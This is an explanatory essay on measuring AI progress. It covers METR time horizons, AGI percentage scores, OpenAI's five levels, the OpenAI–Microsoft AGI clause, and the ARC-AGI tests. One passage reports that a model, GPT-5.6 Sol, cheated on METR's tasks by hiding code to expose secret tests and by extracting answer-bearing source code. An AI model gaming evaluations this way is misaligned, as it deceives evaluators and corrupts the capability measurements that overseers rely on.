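The outcome of the original dispute matters less for levels of general ability, because a level like Competent AGI covers many tasks and sudden gains on individual tasks will mostly average out. An abrupt gain in one skill would justify a cut-off for that skill, but not for general ability unless many skills depended on the same missing component.

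### When a smooth gain makes a real difference

A weakness of the mirage argument is that users, like the hospital waiting for reliable translation software, often care about the pass-or-fail score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it looks sudden under a pass-or-fail metric but smooth under a finer one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) suggests that the answer depends partly on what it means to master a task, not just on the mathematics of the metric.

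Suppose software prepares a payroll with 30 entries, and a clerk has to redo the whole run if one entry is wrong. If the software improves from 80 to 90 percent accuracy per entry, the clerk still redoes 96 runs in 100. If it improves from 95 to 99 percent, the number falls from 79 to 26. The second improvement is smaller in per-entry accuracy, but it's the one that would lead a company to change how it works. A chart of per-entry accuracy would not show the fall in redone runs.

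Now suppose the clerk can find and fix a wrong entry in a minute. The number of errors per run falls from 6 at 80 percent accuracy to 3 at 90 percent, 1.5 at 95 percent and 0.3 at 99 percent, and each improvement saves the clerk time. Whether a smooth gain makes usefulness jump therefore depends on how hard it is to find and fix a mistake. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric depends on human preferences, and they knew of no study that measured whether people's own judgements have such thresholds.

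Even where the jump is real, it comes at a different point for each task. To succeed half the time, a model needs to be right on about 87 percent of steps if the task has 5 steps, 97.7 percent if it has 30 and 99.3 percent if it has 100. A payroll company could sensibly draw a line near the middle figure. A scheme for general ability has to draw one line for everybody, and most users would find that their own threshold lies somewhere else. The overall effect could then be gradual even if each company experienced a jump. (Models that notice and correct their own mistakes also do better than the formula predicts, which moves the thresholds again.)

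Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) bases its safety planning on the assumption that general capability is unlikely to jump far ahead of inputs such as computing power and research effort if those inputs grow fairly smoothly. It calls this assumption approximate continuity. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time if the inputs grew quickly. The payroll example is compatible with this assumption, since the software improves smoothly and only its usefulness jumps.

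### How METR measures a time horizon

If levels risk inventing thresholds, the obvious alternative is a continuous measure. The best-known one comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed it because benchmark scores are hard to relate to real work. Their 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has five steps:

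1. METR assembles a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates.
3. It runs the AI system six times on each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
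4. It fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the time people need.
5. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The fourth step fits a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. It can be written as ln(P/(1−P)) = β × ln(h/t), where P is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so P is 50 percent.

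A time horizon of two hours doesn't mean the system works for two hours, since AI agents usually finish much faster than people. It also doesn't mean the system has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

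The 50 percent success rate used to define a time horizon is itself a cut-off. METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success and 27 minutes at 80 percent, on the same tasks. Those two points determine the fitted curve relating success rate to task length, so readers can calculate the time horizon at other success rates.

| Success rate required | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 |
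|---|---|
| 99% | about 7 seconds |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes (METR's estimate) |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes (METR's estimate) |
| 20% | about 52 hours |

The top and bottom rows are extrapolations, not measurements. METR declines to publish a 99 percent horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. All five rows describe the same model on the same suite, and a headline writer could have used any of them. Someone who wants to hand over a job without checking it needs the upper rows, while someone who can easily discard failures might be happy with the bottom row.

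METR's defence is that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates, so the choice between them affects the height of the line much more than its slope. This is a good reply for anyone interested in the pace of progress, but it's less help to someone who hears "almost five hours" and concludes that the model can replace half a day of an employee's work.

The gap between the two horizons also shows the limits of the 30-step example. If every task were a chain of equally risky steps, and longer tasks had proportionally more steps, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, or 93 minutes. METR reported 27 minutes. Length is evidently only part of what makes these tasks hard for a model. GPT-5's results also suggest this, since it consistently succeeded at some tasks and consistently failed at others.

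### The same series on two axes

The choice of axis matters too. The table below shows where eight models would sit on a chart 20 centimetres tall, with GPT-2 at the bottom and Claude Opus 4.5 at the top. The first three horizons come from METR's original suite and the others from the larger suite METR (2026) introduced in January. METR combines results from the two in the same way to calculate its long-run trend.

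| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Height on a linear axis | Height on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 0.01 cm | 3.3 cm |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 0.04 cm | 6.3 cm |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 0.2 cm | 10.2 cm |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 3.8 cm | 16.3 cm |
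| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 7.6 cm | 17.9 cm |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 13.4 cm | 19.1 cm |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 20 cm | 20 cm |

On the linear axis, four years of progress up to GPT-4 fit into the bottom two millimetres, and the line climbs 16 centimetres during 2025. A reader would naturally think something had happened that year. On the logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same height, GPT-4 is already halfway up and 2025 looks like a continuation. Both charts are accurate. The linear one shows how many hours of work each model added to the horizon, and the logarithmic one shows by what factor the horizon grew.

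A straight line on a logarithmic axis can also mislead, because it suggests that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, and found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The seventeenfold increase from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet covers most of the 2-to-30-minute range, so part of it was relatively easy to achieve.

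Estimates of the speed of progress depend on the start date and the tasks used. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the time-horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and considers the new suite an improvement worth the change.

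### When the long tasks ran out

The January suite had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them. As models began to succeed on most of the suite, their estimated horizons depended increasingly on a few long tasks and a few decisions about analysis. In March, METR (2026) described a curve-fitting mistake whose correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and had less effect on older ones. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but the suite could not reliably measure progress beyond that point, much as a scheme of capability levels doesn't show progress beyond its highest level.

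In June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard agent software. In one case it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

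| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. At METR's doubling time of 89 days, that is more than a year of progress, and the gap comes entirely from how the cheating attempts were marked. Each way of marking them has a flaw. A cheating model may have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals and didn't reach the Critical threshold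 for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. The important decision was whether the model had reached a capability level, and METR had to make it without a usable estimate.

The horizons can be uncertain even when nobody cheats. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, reran the analysis allowing for error in the human times. The doubling times moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, and an error as large as the typical difference between human testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, that gives a range from about 2 hours 20 minutes to more than 12 hours. The post has had little scrutiny, and its pseudonymous writer says that AI wrote practically all the code, but the result agrees with METR's experience that the trend is more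 stable than any single value.

A deeper objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that AI systems handle much shorter tasks in real research than forecasters expect from extrapolating METR's chart or the ECI. He also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. Four months is a short time to judge a growth rate, and companies may give AI different tasks as it improves. Still, METR itself has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

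METR revised its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving quickly on tasks where a program could check the answer, but they were weaker on tasks that required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

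### A percentage of AGI

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, divides cognition into ten domains and scores AI systems as a percentage. Each domain contributes up to 10 points, and 100 percent means that a system matches a well-educated adult in every domain. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher, with gains in seven domains, mainly reasoning, mathematics and hearing. The scores for storing long-term memories, retrieving them and working quickly did not change, and both models got zero for storing memories. Those three domains account for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 is still missing. Someone who saw only the total could estimate that, at the same rate, the remaining points would take about three and a half years, without knowing that more than half of them are in domains with no recent progress.

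Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, rejects such estimates altogether. He argues that there is no known list of steps to general intelligence, so nobody can count how many are left. He also argues that passing a test doesn't show whether a system used a general method or one that works only on that test. He cites another estimate, also from 2025, that AI had achieved 88 percent of the necessary capabilities.

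Roitblat's argument undermines expressing the total as a percentage, but the ten domain scores are still useful because readers can check each one against its own tests. A student who gets 57 percent in an exam has answered 57 percent of the questions correctly, but is not necessarily 57 percent of the way to being a doctor. Hendrycks and colleagues print the domain scores beside the total, but newspapers and politicians are more likely to repeat the total.

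## OpenAI's five levels and the AGI clause in its Microsoft contract

OpenAI's scheme consists of five names without numbers, so it has no total for people to repeat. Executives presented it to employees at an all-hands meeting on July 9, 2024, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024) made it public two days later. Senior leaders had drawn it up and regarded it as a work in progress. They planned to show it to investors, collect comments and perhaps adjust the levels.

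OpenAI executives told staff that the company was at Level 1 and nearly at Level 2. At the same meeting, they demonstrated a GPT-4 research project that, according to Bloomberg's unnamed source, OpenAI thought showed some new skills close to human reasoning.

Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the short definitions of the levels from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg had reproduced. Bloomberg's article describes some of them more fully.

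| Level | Short definition in OpenAI's document | Fuller description in Bloomberg's article |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | AI that can interact with people in conversational language |
| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days taking actions for a user |
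| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

The two columns don't always describe the same thing. For example, a search engine can aid in invention, but few people would call it an innovator.

### Placing a system without cut-offs

OpenAI's levels describe different kinds of system, and the company published no tests or scores to go with them, so a system's placement can be disputed. Level 3, for example, covers agents, which the short definition describes as systems that can take actions. ChatGPT could already use outside tools through plugins in 2023, as Narayanan and Kapoor mention in AI Snake Oil, so GPT-4 was arguably an agent a year before OpenAI told its staff that the company was still at Level 1.

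The fuller description is stricter, but it doesn't specify whether the days measure how long the AI system runs or how long a person would need to do the same work. An AI system may finish in an hour what takes a person three days, and it could also run for three days and achieve very little. The description doesn't include a success rate either. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was minutes or days depending on the success rate required, so the same model could easily qualify as an agent or fall far short.

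OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, updated the placement ten weeks after the meeting, when the company had released a preview of its reasoning model o1. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) reports that he said at a T-Mobile event that o1 was taking OpenAI from the first level to the beginning of the second, and that Level 2 "enables level three relatively quickly". He also compared o1 to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and expected similarly large improvements to follow. If he was right, most of the progress in reasoning would happen after the label had changed to Reasoners.

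"On the cusp" and "the beginning" are positions inside a level, so OpenAI's own leaders evidently wanted a finer scale than the one they had drawn up. Such positions are meaningful only if there is a quantity to measure, and one can be invented for Level 3. Suppose an agent has to complete tasks that take a person 24 working hours, the first Reasoner manages one-hour tasks, and a new system manages five-hour tasks. The new system has covered 4 of the 23 additional hours, or 17 percent of the way. Counted in doublings, it has covered 2.3 of 4.6, so it is halfway. If task length doubles every 89 days, METR's figure for the years since 2024, the system will reach Level 3 in six to seven months. Calling it halfway is therefore useful for estimating the wait, but greatly overstates how much work the system can take over today.

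Even this rough calculation isn't possible for the step from Agents to Innovators, because OpenAI named no quantity that grows from one level to the next. The order of the levels is also a guess. A removals firm can run for decades without employing anyone with a doctorate, so an AI system might be able to do a modest organisation's work without ever having had the doctorate-level problem-solving ability that Bloomberg attributed to Reasoners.

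Forecasts about the levels have the same problem. Altman's prediction that Level 3 would follow quickly looks right if an agent is anything that takes actions. OpenAI's o3, released seven months later, could search the web and use tools as part of its reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it did a decent job as a generalist agent, but noted that nobody had yet released a useful AI agent for booking travel. Someone who requires several days of dependable work could therefore call the prediction wrong, at least for that year, and the published scheme gives no way to settle the disagreement.

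Vague levels have one advantage over precise ones. Without a cut-off, a 2-point gain can't move a system up a level and so look like a large improvement. But the developer then decides when its own system has moved up. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, suggested that being on the verge of Level 2 was convenient to announce because it showed that OpenAI was neither falling behind nor rushing ahead. This is speculation about motives, though a published test would have left less room for such speculation.

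### From levels to dates

Altman's later comments moved away from distinct steps. In January 2025 he told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term" and that each of the five levels would count as AGI to some people, according to Enlightened Spectator, a Substack newsletter. The same month he wrote on his blog that OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", and Fortune (2025) reported his prediction that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. According to the notes on a later talk, Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the 'Core AI Subscription'*, the progression from assistants to agents will feel continuous.

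OpenAI doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn the five levels, but it has not framed its recent public goals as levels. In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

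This is easier to check than "AI that can aid in invention", since it includes a length of time and the researcher goal has a deadline. But OpenAI made the measurements itself. According to the trade publication Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. Readers will disagree about how much help an intern may have. Intern and researcher are also two named levels in a fixed order, so OpenAI has in effect replaced its five undated levels with a shorter scheme that includes a date.

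### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI's five levels do not include the term AGI, although a great deal of money depended on that term and none depended on the levels. Goldman noticed the omission the day after Bloomberg's report and asked whether AGI would arrive at Level 4, Level 5 or some future Level 6. She asked because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft treated pre-AGI technology differently from AGI.

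The distinction goes back to 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for its research. OpenAI's 2018 charter had defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An early 2026 Reuters column, *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, observes that the clause was probably an easy concession for Microsoft when AGI seemed remote.

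The companies changed the clause several times.

| Version | How AGI would be established | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board decides | Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms, which did not cover AGI |
| 2023, as later reported | OpenAI has systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel verifies it | Exclusive rights, revenue payments and access to research methods |
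| April 2026 | No test | Nothing |

The first version of the clause settled who would decide whether AGI had been reached but left the standard loose. The charter's definition doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform, how much of the economy counts as "most", or how to measure this before companies had put the system to work. Answering these questions gave the OpenAI board a lot of power, and the company stood to keep more of its technology and revenue if the board decided that a system was AGI. The board's membership also changed almost entirely after November 2023, when it dismissed Altman and he returned, and the old and new boards could easily have disagreed about whether the same system met the definition.

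The second version set a profit threshold. In December 2024 The Information described documents under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which totaled about $100 billion. This protected the investors by letting them earn their full return before their rights ended, and accountants can measure profit. However, the reported condition was the *ability* to generate the profit. A product earning $5 billion a year would take 20 years to earn $100 billion, so anyone who wanted to declare AGI sooner would have to rely on a forecast.

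The $100 billion figure also had little to do with general ability. A coding assistant that could do nothing else might eventually earn that much, while a system that matched people at everything might not if rivals offered equally good systems and drove the price down. The test made the term "AGI" easier to apply by changing its meaning, and members of the public would not have guessed what the contract meant by it.

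The third version of the clause came with OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Fortune (2025) reported that the negotiations with Microsoft took almost a year and were the main obstacle to the conversion. OpenAI (2025), in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, which Reuters put at about 20 percent, until the panel verified AGI.

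The panel dealt with the conflict of interest, but OpenAI did not announce who would choose its members or what standard they would apply. In February 2026 the companies said the contract's definition of AGI was unchanged but did not publish it. It is therefore unclear whether the panel would have judged AGI by economically valuable work, potential profit or something else.

The same agreement began to replace the AGI threshold with dates. The original licence had excluded AGI, but Microsoft's licence to models and products would now last through 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 at the latest.

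OpenAI never took a declaration to the panel. According to the Reuters column, Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. Nothing in the contract changed, and GeekWire reported in February 2026 that Microsoft still had its exclusive licence and its share of revenue.

On April 27, 2026, the companies removed the threshold. *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Microsoft would also stop paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) described as Microsoft's return for giving up exclusivity.

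OpenAI's announcement gave simplicity and predictability as the reasons for the change and did not mention AGI. The Reuters column, written before the amendment, suggests a fuller explanation. It argued that attaching an unclear trigger to huge sums made a dispute almost inevitable, and that the uncertainty was awkward for a company preparing to go public. Altman had told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing" and that "we're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". A vague condition causes little trouble while everyone thinks it is decades away, but the two sides have reason to fight over its meaning once one of them thinks it may be met next year.

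AGI may still appear in OpenAI's contracts. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $35 billion to come later. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that the later payment would depend on a stock-market listing or an AGI milestone. The public filing confirms the listing as one trigger, but the other is redacted. GeekWire took Altman's comment to CNBC as a sign that the redacted milestone is not AGI. But Altman ruled out deals that end when AGI is reached, whereas this milestone would trigger a payment.

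### The "AGI era"

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He told reporters that in a few years people might date the creation of AGI to around this model. According to Fortune (2026), he had once expected AGI to arrive all at once and now thought it had come gradually.

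Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack cited by the technology writer Siegler. He did not claim to have measured anything. OpenAI's launch materials also made no formal claim to have reached AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The coverage of the briefing is about AGI, not the five levels.

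Days before the launch, Altman reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best "an irrelevant marketing ..." (Hindustan Times, 2026). He doesn't object to thresholds in general, since in July he had announced that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses humans, had arrived. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that claim, along with an expert's doubts about the evidence for it, in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*.

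OpenAI's charter has defined AGI the same way since at least 2019, but Brockman did not use that definition when he said the "AGI era" had arrived. The closest thing OpenAI has to a test of the definition is GDPval, its own benchmark of economically valuable tasks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* pointed out that GDPval was missing from the launch materials. The newsletter techtrenches.dev made the same observation but acknowledged that a high GDPval score would not have proved AGI, since the benchmark consists of one-off tasks and not whole jobs.

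Bauschard (2026) argues in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that it is harder to disprove that an era has begun than that a threshold has been crossed. "Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work" could be disproved next week, whereas "People may look back on this as the beginning" can't be disproved until people have looked back, and perhaps not even then.

The newsletter also counted 129 days between the contract amendment and Brockman's remarks. Before the amendment, formally declaring AGI would have started a verification process with billions of dollars at stake, so OpenAI's leaders had reason to be careful. Afterwards they could use the term AGI freely. The timing fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that Brockman was impressed by Astra, the best model OpenAI had released. The newsletter itself says the dates show the order of events and don't establish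 a motive. Altman's podcast remark, made while the clause was in force, suggests that the contract had never stopped OpenAI's leaders from talking loosely about AGI.

### Was AGI a milestone after all?

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote "AGI is not a milestone" after the release of o3 in April 2025, when the clause was still in force. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a milestone for the Manhattan Project. The explosion left no doubt that the scientists had succeeded, and the weapon changed the war and world politics almost immediately. They expect that no test will show so clearly that AGI has been built, and that its effects will spread slowly. They conclude that a company's declaration that it has built AGI is "not an actionable event" and has no implications for businesses, developers, policymakers or safety.

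Taken literally, this was wrong about at least two businesses, OpenAI and Microsoft. If OpenAI had declared AGI and the panel had verified it, Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, which was about a fifth.

The counterexample does less damage to Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument, which is about the technology, because the consequences would have come from the contract. A contract can make a threshold matter a great deal to the companies that signed it, even if nothing special happens to the technology at that point. A clause that two companies wrote and later deleted therefore can't refute the argument.

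The history of the clause supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that it is hard to tell when AGI has arrived. They sort definitions of AGI into those based on a system's impact on the world, its internal workings and its behaviour in tests. They argue that impact depends on where people choose to use AI as well as on the system itself, so nobody can judge it until adoption, which is slow, is well advanced. The charter's definition and the profit test are both about impact. To decide whether AGI had arrived, OpenAI and Microsoft tried a board, a profit test and a panel of experts, and nobody has ever had to show that any of the three would work. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that companies would have large incentives to call some near-future system AGI, and that people could meaningfully make that judgement only in retrospect, which is how Brockman framed his claim, as an imagined look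 back.

They doubt that even AI systems that improve themselves, the one exception they allow, would cause a sudden jump. They argue that computing costs, slow data collection and researchers' habit of crowding into fashionable ideas would still hold research back, and that people would take time to adopt the results. They still want early warning of self-improvement, but not from a definition of AGI, since a system might count as AGI and be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself and not count as AGI. On this view, OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher is a more useful milestone than AGI because it concerns the ability that could cause a jump.

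But an early-warning system needs a threshold. Someone has to decide in advance how much of a laboratory's research an AI system may do before the laboratory has to act, and 40 percent will look as arbitrary as 35. Narayanan and Kapoor's exception therefore reintroduces a threshold, though it isn't called AGI.

For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a model or whether a payment is due, an arbitrary line is often better than an argument about each case, even if capability grows smoothly. The AGI clause shows that both sides also have to be able to recognise the line.

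Insurers learned this from catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster occurs. The Reuters column describes a five-year legal fight over one bond's coverage after a 2008 hurricane. The industry has since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as wind speed at a particular place. Drug companies similarly make some payments depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration has approved a medicine by a certain date.

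A precise threshold can miss what it is meant to track, since a storm can flatten a city while the wind gauge stays just below the agreed speed. The $100 billion test had the same weakness. It was easier to measure than the charter's definition, but further from what people mean by general intelligence.

A decision about AI needs a cut-off, but the cut-off doesn't have to be a level of capability. OpenAI and Microsoft eventually chose triggers that are easier to observe. The years 2030 and 2032 are arbitrary, and so presumably is the total cap, but no expert panel is needed to determine whether a date has passed. Similarly, under the 2025 agreement, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before any declaration, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, which engineers can measure.

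Some decisions don't need a threshold. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft could have shrunk gradually as OpenAI's models improved, so that no single judgement was worth billions, but both companies would have needed a continuous measure they trusted. OpenAI released Astra in stages, first to a limited group of organisations and later more widely.

A capability level did affect that release. In the same week as Brockman's remarks, OpenAI designated Astra the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. According to Business Standard, this means the model can find unknown weaknesses and attack well-defended systems largely without help. OpenAI restricted the model's most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users. "Largely" and "well-defended" leave room for argument, much as "most economically valuable work" does, but the Critical label came with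 restrictions, unlike the "AGI era."

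## The ARC-AGI tests and the charge of moving the goalposts

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for measuring how far AI is from human-level intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that develops the games, confirmed the score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The foundation had already followed two earlier tests with harder ones. To anyone who expected a high score to settle whether AI had reached AGI, this looks like moving the goalposts.

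The charge is older than the ARC tests. People tend to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, which is known as the "AI effect". In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. After IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996, Hofstadter told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

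Hofstadter lowered his opinion of chess just as a machine was mastering it, but he also had a good reason. He had predicted that a great chess program would be good at other things, and Deep Blue could only play chess, so he learned something about chess. The same argument gets weaker each time someone uses it, though, because a person who concludes after every success that the task never required intelligence has a belief that no evidence can change.

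### ARC-AGI-1 and o3

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 with a paper called *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that a developer can make a system skilled at almost any task with enough training data, so skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence. He proposed instead to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. In each ARC task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorised answers shouldn't help. People take about 30 seconds per task on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version.

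| Version | What the solver has to do | Early AI score | Later AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | About 20% (2020 contest) | 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with rules that take several steps | About 4% | 54% (December 2025), over 90% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Explore a game without instructions and win it | 0.5% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test software (September 2026) |

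In the 2019 paper, Chollet called the test a work in progress and listed its weaknesses. But he also thought that any program that solved it as well as people do could learn a wide range of tasks from a handful of demonstrations, including tasks that normally require human-like intelligence.

Progress was slow until 2024, when the best contest entry reached 53.5 percent. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent under a spending limit and 87.5 percent with far more computing power. The Science News article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reported Chollet's estimate that o3 cost about $30 per task in its efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one.

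Chollet called the result a breakthrough and repeated what he and his colleagues had said all year, that passing the test was not the same as achieving AGI. He pointed out that o3 still failed some very easy tasks, and he expected it to score below 30 percent on the next version of the test, which was already on its way. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

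So Chollet had warned people in advance, but his claims for the test became more modest. *ARC-AGI-3* describes systems like o3 as the first based on language models to show "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The 2019 paper had led readers to expect much more than that. Perhaps o3 didn't solve the puzzles the way Chollet had in mind, as its cost suggests, or perhaps the puzzles required less intelligence than he had thought, as Hofstadter found with chess.

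Other critics objected to the test itself, so they can't be accused of abandoning a standard they once accepted. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that there was nothing general about ARC because it was "so specific and weird". José Hernández-Orallo, of the Universitat Politècnica de València, thought it might only measure how well a model recognises images.

### ARC-AGI-2

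ARC-AGI-2 came out three months after the o3 result. It has the same coloured grids, but the rules take several steps, and people need about 300 seconds per task instead of 30. The foundation tested the tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure each one was solvable.

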